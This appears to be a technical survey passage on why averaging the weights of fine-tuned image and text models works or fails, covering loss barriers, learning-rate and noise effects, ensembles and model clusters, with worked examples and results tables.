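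Zhou, Yang and colleagues prove only a weak bound on the classification error of a mixture of two networks. If each network has an error rate of at most ε and their features mix linearly, every mixture has an error rate of at most 2ε, because it can be wrong only on images that at least one of the networks gets wrong. CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet have error rates of about 20%, so the bound would allow their average to have an error rate of 40%, far higher than researchers have measured.

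### How features can mix linearly in a nonlinear network

Cross-task linearity is compatible with the evidence that fine-tuned CLIP models are not linear in their weights, although the two seem to conflict. A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and output w₁w₂ illustrates this. Its weights start at (1, 1), and fine-tuning produces two models, A = (3.2, 2.1) and B = (2.8, 1.9).

| Point | Real output | Linear approximation at the start |
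|---|---|---|
| A | 6.72 | 4.30 |
| B | 5.32 | 3.70 |
| Weight average (3.0, 2.0) | 6.00 | 4.00 |

The linear approximation of model A's output is off by 2.42. But the two models' actual outputs average 6.02, and the weight-averaged model's output differs from that by only 0.02. Both models moved far from the starting point in nearly the same direction, so they share most of the nonlinear change.

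The same calculation works for a layer with weight matrices W_A and W_B and incoming features H_A and H_B:

$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)\cdot\tfrac12(H_A+H_B)=\tfrac12(W_AH_A+W_BH_B)-\tfrac14(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)$$

The error is the last term, the product of the difference in weights and the difference in incoming features. It is small when either difference is small, and it can also be small when the weight differences act on directions in which the features barely differ. Zhou, Yang and colleagues use the name "commutativity" for the case where the error is zero, because swapping the two networks' incoming features then leaves the sum of their outputs at that layer unchanged.

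The nonlinear function that follows requires a separate condition. For max(0, z), mixing the two models' inputs to the function gives the same result as mixing its outputs if a unit is active in both models or inactive in both. Zhou, Yang and colleagues prove that features mix linearly in networks built from such units if commutativity and an approximate form of this additivity both hold. Their proof does not cover self-attention, so it only suggests a mechanism for vision transformers.

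Models fine-tuned on different tasks have less in common, since their task vectors are often nearly perpendicular. Suppose both task vectors have length l and the angle between them is φ, and suppose an output curves by the same amount q in every direction. To second order, the linear approximation at the start misses each model's output by ½ql². The weight average misses the mean of the two outputs by

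$$\tfrac18\,q\,\lVert\tau_1-\tau_2\rVert^2=\tfrac14\,q\,l^2(1-\cos\varphi)$$

This error is a quarter of the first when the task vectors are 60 degrees apart and half of it when they are perpendicular. In both cases, mixing departs modestly less from linearity than the approximation at the start does. The two experiments also used different standards. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues required the linear version to match the real model's accuracy, while Zhou, Chen and colleagues looked for approximate agreement between features.

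In fine-tuned models, each model's weights work well with the other's features. Separately trained networks can reach a similar result when the opposite is true. In the very wide networks of *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, each model's weights produce almost no output from the other model's features, so W_AH_B and W_BH_A are close to zero. The averaged layer then produces a quarter of W_AH_A + W_BH_B instead of half. The signal halves again at every layer, which is why rescaling helps, but the two models' contributions stay equal. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes this as two computations running almost independently inside one network.

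### What pretraining contributes

Zhou, Chen and colleagues prove that the distance between an output of the mixed model and the corresponding mixture of outputs is at most

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\,\kappa_{\max}\,\lVert A-B\rVert^2$$

plus terms that grow with the cube of the distances from a reference point. Here κ_max limits how strongly the output curves at that point. This is the short-moves argument again, applied to the network's outputs instead of its loss. It turns the question of why features mix linearly into the question of why fine-tuned models are close together in a region where the outputs curve little.

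Experiments with small ResNets suggest that pretraining causes features to mix linearly. Features mixed more linearly after more epochs of pretraining, up to the 20 epochs tested, while the number of fine-tuning epochs made little difference. They also mixed more linearly when the pretraining images were more similar to the fine-tuning images, but similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks had little effect. Because these experiments changed one factor at a time, they are better evidence of a cause than measurements on finished models, but nobody has repeated them on CLIP.

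In a simpler comparison for vision transformers, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks on the eight tasks from one shared set of random weights and merged the task vectors. The separate ViT-B/32 models averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, almost the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. Sharing a starting point without pretraining was not enough to make merging work, but the result is less clear-cut because the separate models were also far weaker than fine-tuned CLIP models.

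Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates weight disentanglement, the property that each task vector affects only its own task's images. The 2025 thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* still calls the mechanism an open question.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues try to derive disentanglement from cross-task linearity, but the derivation has two gaps. First, it shows that the merged network's output is approximately a sum of terms that each depend on one task vector, but not that each term leaves the output on other tasks' images unchanged. Second, it assumes that if features mix linearly between networks A and B and between B and C, they also mix linearly between A and C. This isn't true of functions in general. For example, a network whose output had the shape of the L-shaped valley from the discussion of loss barriers would be linear along each arm of the L but not between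 its ends. The assumption may hold for fine-tuned networks, but it is a pattern seen in experiments rather than a consequence of linear mixing.

### The gap between a weight average and an ensemble

Wortsman and colleagues approached the question from the other end. Output ensembles often beat all their members, so a weight average should do so too whenever its loss is close enough to the ensemble's. They derived an approximation for the difference:

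$$L_{\text{avg}}-L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\left[-\frac{d^2L_{\text{avg}}}{d\lambda^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{Y\sim p(x)}\big(\Delta f_Y(x)\big)\right]$$

λ is the second model's share in the average. Δf_Y(x) is the difference between the two models' scores for class Y, and p(x) is the class probabilities the averaged model predicts. The constant β multiplies all the scores, and Wortsman and colleagues choose it to minimize the averaged model's loss.

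The first term is the negative of the loss's curvature along the line. If the loss curves upwards, this term lowers the weight average's loss relative to the ensemble's. The second term, the confidence term, is never negative, so it can only raise the weight average's loss relative to the ensemble's.

The loss is curved along the line from λ = 0 to λ = 1 for two reasons. Cross-entropy is curved, so the loss would curve even if every score changed at a constant rate. This contribution is the variance in the second term. The scores may also change at a varying rate, because the network is not linear in its weights. Only this second effect makes the weight average differ from the ensemble, so the formula subtracts cross-entropy's contribution from the total curvature.

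In the two-image example above, each margin changes steadily by 4 between the models. At the midpoint, the averaged model gives each correct class a probability of 0.73. With β = 1, the curvature and the variance are both 0.73 × 0.27 × 4² ≈ 3.15, so they cancel and the predicted gap is zero, as it should be for a linear network.

Now suppose the scores bend so that both margins are 1.5 at the midpoint instead of 1. The curvature is 3.12 and the variance is 2.39, so the formula predicts that the weight average's loss is 0.09 below the ensemble's; the actual difference is 0.11. For a weight average to beat an ensemble, the loss therefore has to curve upward more than cross-entropy alone would make it curve.

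The confidence term is small if the two models produce similar scores, or if the averaged model is confident. For a change of 4 in the margin, it falls from 3.15 to 0.16 if the probability of the correct class rises from 0.73 to 0.99. The "convex basin" picture describes only the height of the loss, so it leaves this term out. Two lines can have identical loss curves but different confidence terms, because the models at their ends disagree by different amounts.

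Wortsman and colleagues checked the approximation on 21 pairs of CLIP ViT-B/32 models. They fine-tuned the models with learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, two levels of augmentation and two random seeds. Some pairs consisted of a fine-tuned model and the shared starting model. They tested 11 mixtures of each pair on ImageNet and the five shifted test sets.

Without the models trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the predicted gap correlated strongly with the real gap in loss and in error rate, and usually had the right sign. Including those models weakened the agreement, as Wortsman and colleagues expected, because high learning rates move the weights too far for the approximation to be accurate. Fixing β at 1 instead of choosing it made the formula much worse at predicting differences in error rate. The test is encouraging but small, since mixtures of the same pair are closely related and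 the two endpoint mixtures have a gap of zero by definition.

### What makes an average better than its ingredients

The table lists the assumptions each explanation requires to rule out a barrier between two equally good models, and those it requires to show that their average is better than both.

| Explanation | No barrier if | Average better if | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short moves in a bowl | the loss never curves downwards on the line | the loss also curves upwards somewhere on it | why training stays in such a region |
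| Outputs linear in the weights | always, for a convex loss | the models' predictions differ | why averaging works for CLIP models, which are not linear enough |
| Features that mix linearly | the final outputs mix linearly | the predictions differ by enough to outweigh the mixing error | why the features mix this way |
| Small gap to the ensemble | the gap is no larger than the ensemble's gain | the gap is smaller than the ensemble's gain | why the gap is small and the ensemble gains |

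None of these conditions explains why separately trained models end up on different sides of a basin or make different mistakes. For models fine-tuned on one task, random noise in training is a plausible cause, and the results from Jang and colleagues' fifty models suggest that averaging cancels much of it. *Model soups need only one ingredient* also says, in general terms, that averaging reinforces the directions the models share and suppresses the noisy ones. This explanation applies less well to models fine-tuned on different tasks, because their differences include what each has learned about its own task, and averaging shrinks that too.

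The bowl in the short-moves explanation can be in the training loss or the test loss, and an averaged model can do badly on one and well on the other. After six epochs, the average of the four models that Choi and Kim fine-tuned had a training loss of 1.33 on the full set of tasks, compared with 0.06 for a single model trained on everything. Yet their method raised the mean score on eight benchmarks from 54.3 to 57.0. Low training loss cannot explain this gain. Choi and Kim attribute it to the average staying 2.9 times closer to the pretrained weights, which limits overfitting.

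A theory of averaging therefore needs to cover generalization as well as the loss surface. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) derives a bound on the merged model's test error. The bound depends on the fine-tuning settings and applies to several merging methods. The paper describes existing theory as fragmented and well behind practice, especially for models trained on different tasks with different settings.

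## When fine-tuned models are separated by a barrier

Two vision transformers fine-tuned from the same weights can still end up in different basins. The simplest way to create a barrier between them is to raise the learning rate.

### High learning rates

Wortsman and colleagues' maps showed a single low region around two CLIP models fine-tuned at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ or lower. When they repeated the experiment with the second run at 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the first run's rate, the error rose along the line between the two models.

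The learning rates that usually worked best for this model were 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, and Wortsman and colleagues describe 10⁻⁴ as too high. These rates are for AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. With plain gradient descent, the same model needed a rate of about 0.1. At the most extreme rates Wortsman and colleagues tried, fine-tuning made some models less accurate than the starting model.

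A barrier can lower the accuracy of a weight average but not of an output ensemble, so comparing the two gives another sign of the barrier. For pairs of models fine-tuned at low learning rates, the two methods were about equally accurate, but both did better at moderate rates. At high rates, the ensemble was more accurate than the weight average, as we would expect if a barrier separated the models. Even so, these ensembles were less accurate than either method at moderate rates, so greedy selection loses little accuracy by leaving out high-rate models.

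A high learning rate moves the weights farther, which leaves room for a higher barrier. It also makes training noisier.

### The effective noise scale

The noise comes from the random difference between the slope of the loss on one batch and the slope on the whole dataset. The variance of this difference is inversely proportional to the batch size B. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* combines the batch size with the learning rate η and the momentum μ in one number, the effective noise scale:

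$$\tilde S=\frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)}$$

Momentum, μ, is the fraction of the previous step that the optimizer carries into the next one. With a learning rate of η, a single batch's slope therefore moves the weights in proportion to η, then μη, then μ²η and so on, which adds up to η/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.9, each batch eventually has ten times the effect it would have without momentum. At that momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128 give a noise scale of 0.0078, and halving both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged.

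The full expression also includes how much the slope varies from image to image, which data augmentation can increase. The short formula omits this variation, so it is best for comparing runs with the same data and augmentation.

The researchers tested the formula on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, using a version of Frankle and colleagues' copying experiment. They trained a network at a constant learning rate and saved its weights at regular intervals. From each saved point, they trained two copies with different random seeds while lowering the learning rate, then averaged the copies' weights. The gain from merging is the averaged model's accuracy minus that of the single models.

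Raising the learning rate reduced the gain with batches of 16 images but increased it with batches of 128 or 256. When the researchers plotted the gain against the noise scale instead, the curves lined up, and the gain rose with noise to a peak and then fell. A DenseNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, showed the same pattern over 1,220 merged models.

The table gives median gains for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 when only one setting changed.

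| Setting | Less noise | Gain | More noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.2 points | 0.2 | 1.2 points |
| Batch size | 256 | almost none | 16 | 1.0 point |
| Momentum | low or none | 0.2 points | 0.9 | 1.0 point |

Better ingredients don't explain the first row, because the single models had similar accuracy at both learning rates, about 75%.

Weight decay had a similar effect in networks with normalization layers. Making the weights larger there leaves the function unchanged, but each training step then changes the function less. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which stops the noise from fading during training.

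The gain from merging is small at low noise because the two copies are too similar. As the learning rate rose, the copies' features became less similar by CKA and the gain increased. The high-rate models also lay in sharper minima, judging by the eight largest curvatures of the loss. These results fit the formula for a bowl-shaped loss, where the gain depends on both the spread of the models and the curvature. They fit less well with the idea that high learning rates help merging by finding flatter minima.

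Gains from merging can fall at high noise even without a barrier. In one set of maps for ResNet-18, both very low and very high noise left a broad, flat corridor between the two copies. The gain disappeared because the loss no longer dipped between them. In other tests, an excessive learning rate or weight decay made merging fail outright.

### Why gains can grow at rates that cause barriers

The same researchers fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on FMoW satellite images at seven learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. They trained three models at each rate and averaged every pair. Runs at the lowest rate lasted 100 epochs and those at the highest lasted 20, so that all reached a training loss near zero.

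The gain from merging rose almost linearly with the learning rate (correlation 0.981), and the gain at 10⁻⁴ was four times as large as at 10⁻⁶. This seems to contradict Wortsman and colleagues, who found a high error barrier at 10⁻⁴.

This is partly because the gain compares the averaged model only with its own ingredients. Averaging two models with 60% accuracy into one that scores 64% is a gain of 4 points, while averaging two models with 68% accuracy into one that scores 70% is a gain of only 2 points, even though the second average is more accurate. On FMoW, the models trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ had the largest gain but were the least accurate on their own. The best averaged models came from a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, at which Wortsman and colleagues found no barrier.

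This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because an average that beats its ingredients can't lie on a high barrier in test error. The two experiments used different models and datasets, and the learning rate at which merging fails seems to depend on both. For example, a ViT-S/16 pretrained on ImageNet still merged well on FMoW at learning rates up to 10⁻³, ten times the highest rate that worked for CLIP. In each case the researchers stopped at the highest rate at which training still converged, so these experiments don't show what happens beyond it.

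The pairing of learning rates also differed. On FMoW, both models in a pair had the same rate, whereas Wortsman and colleagues' map joined a model trained at 3 × 10⁻⁵ to one trained at 3 × 10⁻⁴. A mismatch can affect how well models merge. When the researchers merged an FMoW model with one fine-tuned on RESISC45, similar, moderately high rates worked best. Models trained at 10⁻⁴ were the hardest to combine with models trained at other rates.

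Finally, the gain measures accuracy only at the midpoint, so it could miss a ridge elsewhere on the line or in the training loss.

### Disturbing one of two identical runs

Raising the learning rate changes the noise, the distance travelled and the quality of the final model all at once. Kwok and colleagues isolated a smaller cause. They trained two copies of a network identically except for one change to the weights of one copy at step t:

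$$\theta_t'=\theta_t+\sigma\varepsilon$$

They scaled ε to the typical length of the network's random initial weights, so σ = 0.01 means a change about 1% as large as those weights. In some tests ε was random noise, and in others it was the gradient of the loss on one extra batch, which amounts to one extra training step.

When a ResNet-20 was trained from random weights, slightly changing a single weight at the start was enough to cause a barrier, even though the change was smaller than the differences that hardware normally introduces. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, a change had to be about 10% of the initial weights' size to cause any barrier.

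Fine-tuning was much more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. The table shows results for models fine-tuned from the last pretraining checkpoint, with a change made almost at the start of fine-tuning.

| Size of change, σ | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10: distance | Barrier | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100: distance | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
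| 0.00001 | 39.4 | 0.00 | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 39.5 | 0.00 | 68.1 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 40.4 | 0.00 | 70.7 | 0.01 |

Making the change a thousand times larger hardly affected how far apart the models finished. Even the smallest change grew into a large difference in the weights, but almost no barrier appeared between the models. Two fine-tuning runs can therefore take quite different routes and still produce models with a low-loss line between them.

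The barriers between fine-tuned vision transformers were sometimes larger, especially for the ViT-Base with extra ImageNet training. The training settings may have contributed. Kwok and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 32, while a typical run by Wortsman and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 512. Assuming equal momentum, the formula above gives Kwok and colleagues an effective noise scale 160 times higher. The comparison is rough because the formula describes plain gradient descent and both teams used AdamW. Still, the difference in settings is a good reason not to expect equally high barriers between ordinary CLIP models.

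### Does longer pretraining help?

If pretraining gradually brings a network into a wide basin, longer pretraining should make fine-tuning more stable. The ResNet-50 results fit this. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers were closer to those of networks trained from scratch, but the barriers nearly vanished when they fine-tuned from late checkpoints.

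In the language models, by contrast, more pretraining sometimes led to higher barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The last checkpoint led to the highest barriers on two of five tasks, judging whether a passage answers a question and judging whether one text follows from another. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Later checkpoints led to higher barriers.

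Kwok and colleagues treat the extra ImageNet training of one ViT-Base as longer pretraining, and take its high barriers as further evidence that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less stable. One possible reason, which they suggest for BERT, is that the network overfits its pretraining data and becomes brittle when the task changes.

The evidence for vision transformers is thin because it comes from comparing just two ViT-Base models. The extra training also changed the images and the set of classes, and may have changed the learning-rate schedule, which Kwok and colleagues did not know. Any of these changes could have made the model less stable. A better test would be to fine-tune from checkpoints saved throughout one pretraining run, which they leave to future work. Still, their results give good reason to doubt that more pretraining always makes models easier to average.

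### Different solutions from one start

A barrier may also mean that two models have learned to solve the same task in different ways. Juneja and colleagues found this in BERT models that differed only in their random seed. The seed set the data order and the classification head's initial weights, so the models started with the same pretrained weights but different heads.

In MNLI, one of their tasks, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. It can often get the right answer by checking whether the sentences contain the same words. That shortcut fails on "The doctor thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the doctor", which share every word but describe different events. A separate test set, HANS, contains many sentence pairs that expose this kind of shortcut.

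Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on HANS with the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected, but many pairs from different groups had large barriers between them. These barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences, not just on HANS.

The researchers then grouped a larger set of models by the convexity gap, again using only ordinary sentences, and found two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster relied mainly on shared words, whatever their order, while those in the larger one relied more on sentence structure. A model's cluster predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. The researchers found similar clusters on the task of deciding whether two questions have the same meaning. On a third task, judging grammar, they found a few rare outliers.

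More training did not bring the clusters together. Some models near the boundary moved into the larger cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster settled more firmly there. Reordering the units did not help either, because the matching algorithm found no better order than the existing one.

Separate clusters could help explain why averaging works less well for text classifiers. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged all 32 of their BERT-base models for the grammar task, the averaged model scored 0.0, which is no better than chance, while the best single model scored 59.1. But the models were trained with learning rates ranging from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so a few badly trained models could also have ruined the average.

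### Image models that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied a similar effect in image classifiers. They added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images at a position that indicated the correct class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images relied on the box, while one trained on images without boxes ignored it.

The researchers call two models mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change to an image leave both models' loss unaffected. Moving the box at random would greatly increase the first model's loss but not the second's, so the two are dissimilar. A straight line between them had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the units, but a smooth curved path had none.

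From this and other experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models rely on different mechanisms if no symmetry of the network can remove the barrier between them. They show that this holds for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. But a missing barrier doesn't prove that two models rely on the same cues. In a purely linear model, for instance, any two solutions can be mixed without a barrier, whatever cues they use.

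Lubana and colleagues also took networks that had learned to use the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, there was usually no barrier between the fine-tuned network and the original, and the fine-tuned network still followed the box whenever one was present. At a large rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. A barrier at a high learning rate can therefore be a sign of either a useful change in the network or bad training. Even a small rate led to a barrier for a network trained on images where the box always revealed the class, because it had learned nothing else it could use.

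They then created barriers on purpose. Let θ_C be the original network, θ the one being fine-tuned, and L_box the loss on images with boxes. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), adds this term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal L_B=\mathbb E_t\,\big|\,1-L_{\text{box}}\big((1-t)\theta+t\theta_C\big)\big|$$

Here t is a random position on the line between the networks. Minimizing the term pushes the loss on that line towards 1, which forces θ away from the original network's basin. Another term penalizes differences between the network's average features for each class with and without the box. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. In both cases, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without them.

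| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | CBFT |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box on a randomly chosen picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, the correct answer is the class that the box indicates, whatever the picture shows. The network still chose that class 83% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but only at about the rate of random guessing after CBFT. Both added terms contributed to the improvement, so the barrier alone does not account for it.

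### What carries over to vision transformers

Neither study shows that fine-tuned vision transformers form separate clusters, because Lubana and colleagues used convolutional networks and the other study used BERT, which processes text. But BERT is a transformer, so the transformer architecture doesn't prevent separate clusters from forming.

Juneja and colleagues suggest, but do not test, two reasons why image classifiers might form fewer clusters. These models may combine many local textures and shapes, whereas understanding a sentence depends on a single structure that covers all of it. They may also behave almost linearly early in training, which would lead different runs into the same basin.

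Jang and colleagues fine-tuned fifty CLIP models and found that all the pairs were nearly the same distance apart, which is some evidence against clusters. In Juneja and colleagues' experiments, ordinary distance between models separated the clusters about as well as the convexity gap did. If the CLIP models had formed similar clusters, pairs within a cluster should have been closer than pairs from different clusters. The CLIP result covers only one set of training settings.

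Some barriers between vision transformers reflect differences in what the models compute. For ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, Kwok and colleagues found that models separated by higher barriers had less similar features in the last block. They did not test which cues the models used, which would require images where, for example, the background suggests one class and the object's shape suggests another.

### The cost of sharing a basin

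Models that share a basin can be averaged, but they also tend to have more mistakes in common, which limits the gain from ensembling their outputs.

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured this cost with five ResNet-50s pretrained separately on ImageNet. They compared ensembles of five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with ensembles of five models each fine-tuned from a different one. They did this for pretraining with labels and for BYOL, which doesn't use labels. Models fine-tuned from the same network had no significant drop in accuracy along the lines between them.

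| Pretraining | Dataset | One start | Five starts | Gap | StarSSE, one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.69% | 0.17 | 97.39% |
| With labels | CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.82% | 1.17 | 86.30% |
| With labels | SUN397 | 62.23% | 64.65% | 2.42 | 64.20% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.14% | 0.17 | 98.06% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 88.10% | 0.77 | 87.63% |
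| Without labels | SUN397 | 65.77% | 67.04% | 1.27 | 66.37% |

The gaps vary widely, mostly with the difficulty of the dataset. Using five starts removed 4% to 8% of the errors in every row. It also required pretraining five networks instead of one, and pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning.

The last column shows an attempt to get more varied models from one starting point. Sadrtdinov and colleagues first tried snapshot ensembling, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during a single run and saves a model at the end of each cycle. Short cycles with low learning rates produced models that were too similar. Long cycles with high rates moved the network out of the pretrained basin, and both the single models and the ensemble got worse. The best settings kept the network inside the basin but covered more of it.

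Sadrtdinov and colleagues' own version, StarSSE, fine-tunes one model normally and then trains each of the others from that model in a separate cycle, so later models don't drift farther and farther from the pretrained weights. StarSSE closed between 39% and 81% of the gap in five of the six cases. In the sixth, CIFAR-10 with labelled pretraining, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Its models can also be averaged into a soup, and the researchers report that the method is effective for CLIP on ImageNet too.

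People who want one averaged model lose little by fine-tuning from a single pretrained network, because models fine-tuned from separately pretrained networks generally can't be averaged anyway. The restriction mainly hurts people who could run an ensemble instead.

### Finding variety inside one basin

The gap between one starting point and several could arise because a basin contains too little variety, or because ordinary training fails to find the variety it contains. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between these explanations using networks trained from scratch.

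Researchers built one ensemble from five ResNet-20s with different random starts. For another, they trained a single network until copies of it would remain connected after further training, then trained five copies with different data orders. To check whether each group shared a basin, they measured the accuracy of random mixtures of all five models' weights.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
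|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, separate starts | 94.4% | 78.2% | 62.9% |
| Ensemble, shared early training | 94.2% | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Change in accuracy when mixing weights, separate starts | −71.7 points | −68.2 points | −53.8 points |
| Change in accuracy when mixing weights, shared early training | −0.1 points | +0.9 points | +0.8 points |

This seems at first to agree with Sadrtdinov and colleagues, because the connected models could be mixed safely but made a weaker ensemble on the two harder datasets. Lion and colleagues then tried to move the separately trained networks into one basin by reordering their units. Even after they aligned all five networks together, random mixtures on CIFAR-100 still lost 41 points.

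A different method worked better. They took a point early in one network's training, after which copies would stay in the same basin. From there they trained a new network to imitate a network from another basin, using a technique called distillation. For each image, the loss was

$$(1-\beta)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_j^{\tau}\,\Vert\,p_\theta^{\tau}\big)-\beta\log p_\theta(y)$$

Here p_j and p_θ are the class probabilities from the imitated network and the new network. KL measures how much they differ, and the temperature τ makes both sets of probabilities less extreme. With β = 1, the new network would learn only from the correct labels y, as in ordinary training. Lion and colleagues used β = 0.2, which put most of the weight on imitation.

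They obtained a varied set of models inside one basin by imitating a different network each time. For the ResNets, an ensemble of these models came much closer to the accuracy of the separately trained networks. A single basin can therefore hold much of the variety found across several, though ordinary training didn't find that variety.

Lion and colleagues present this method as a way to study the loss surface. It does not reduce the compute needed to build an ensemble, because it requires separately trained networks first. They also tested vision transformers but deliberately excluded pretrained ones, because a shared pretrained starting point would have affected the comparison. It is still unknown whether CLIP's basin holds as much variety.

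Greater variety among fine-tuned models may not improve an ensemble much. Kwok and colleagues combined the outputs of their original and disturbed networks. The ensemble became more accurate as the two networks' features became less similar for ResNet-20, but not for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Pushing such transformers apart could therefore create a barrier without producing a better ensemble.
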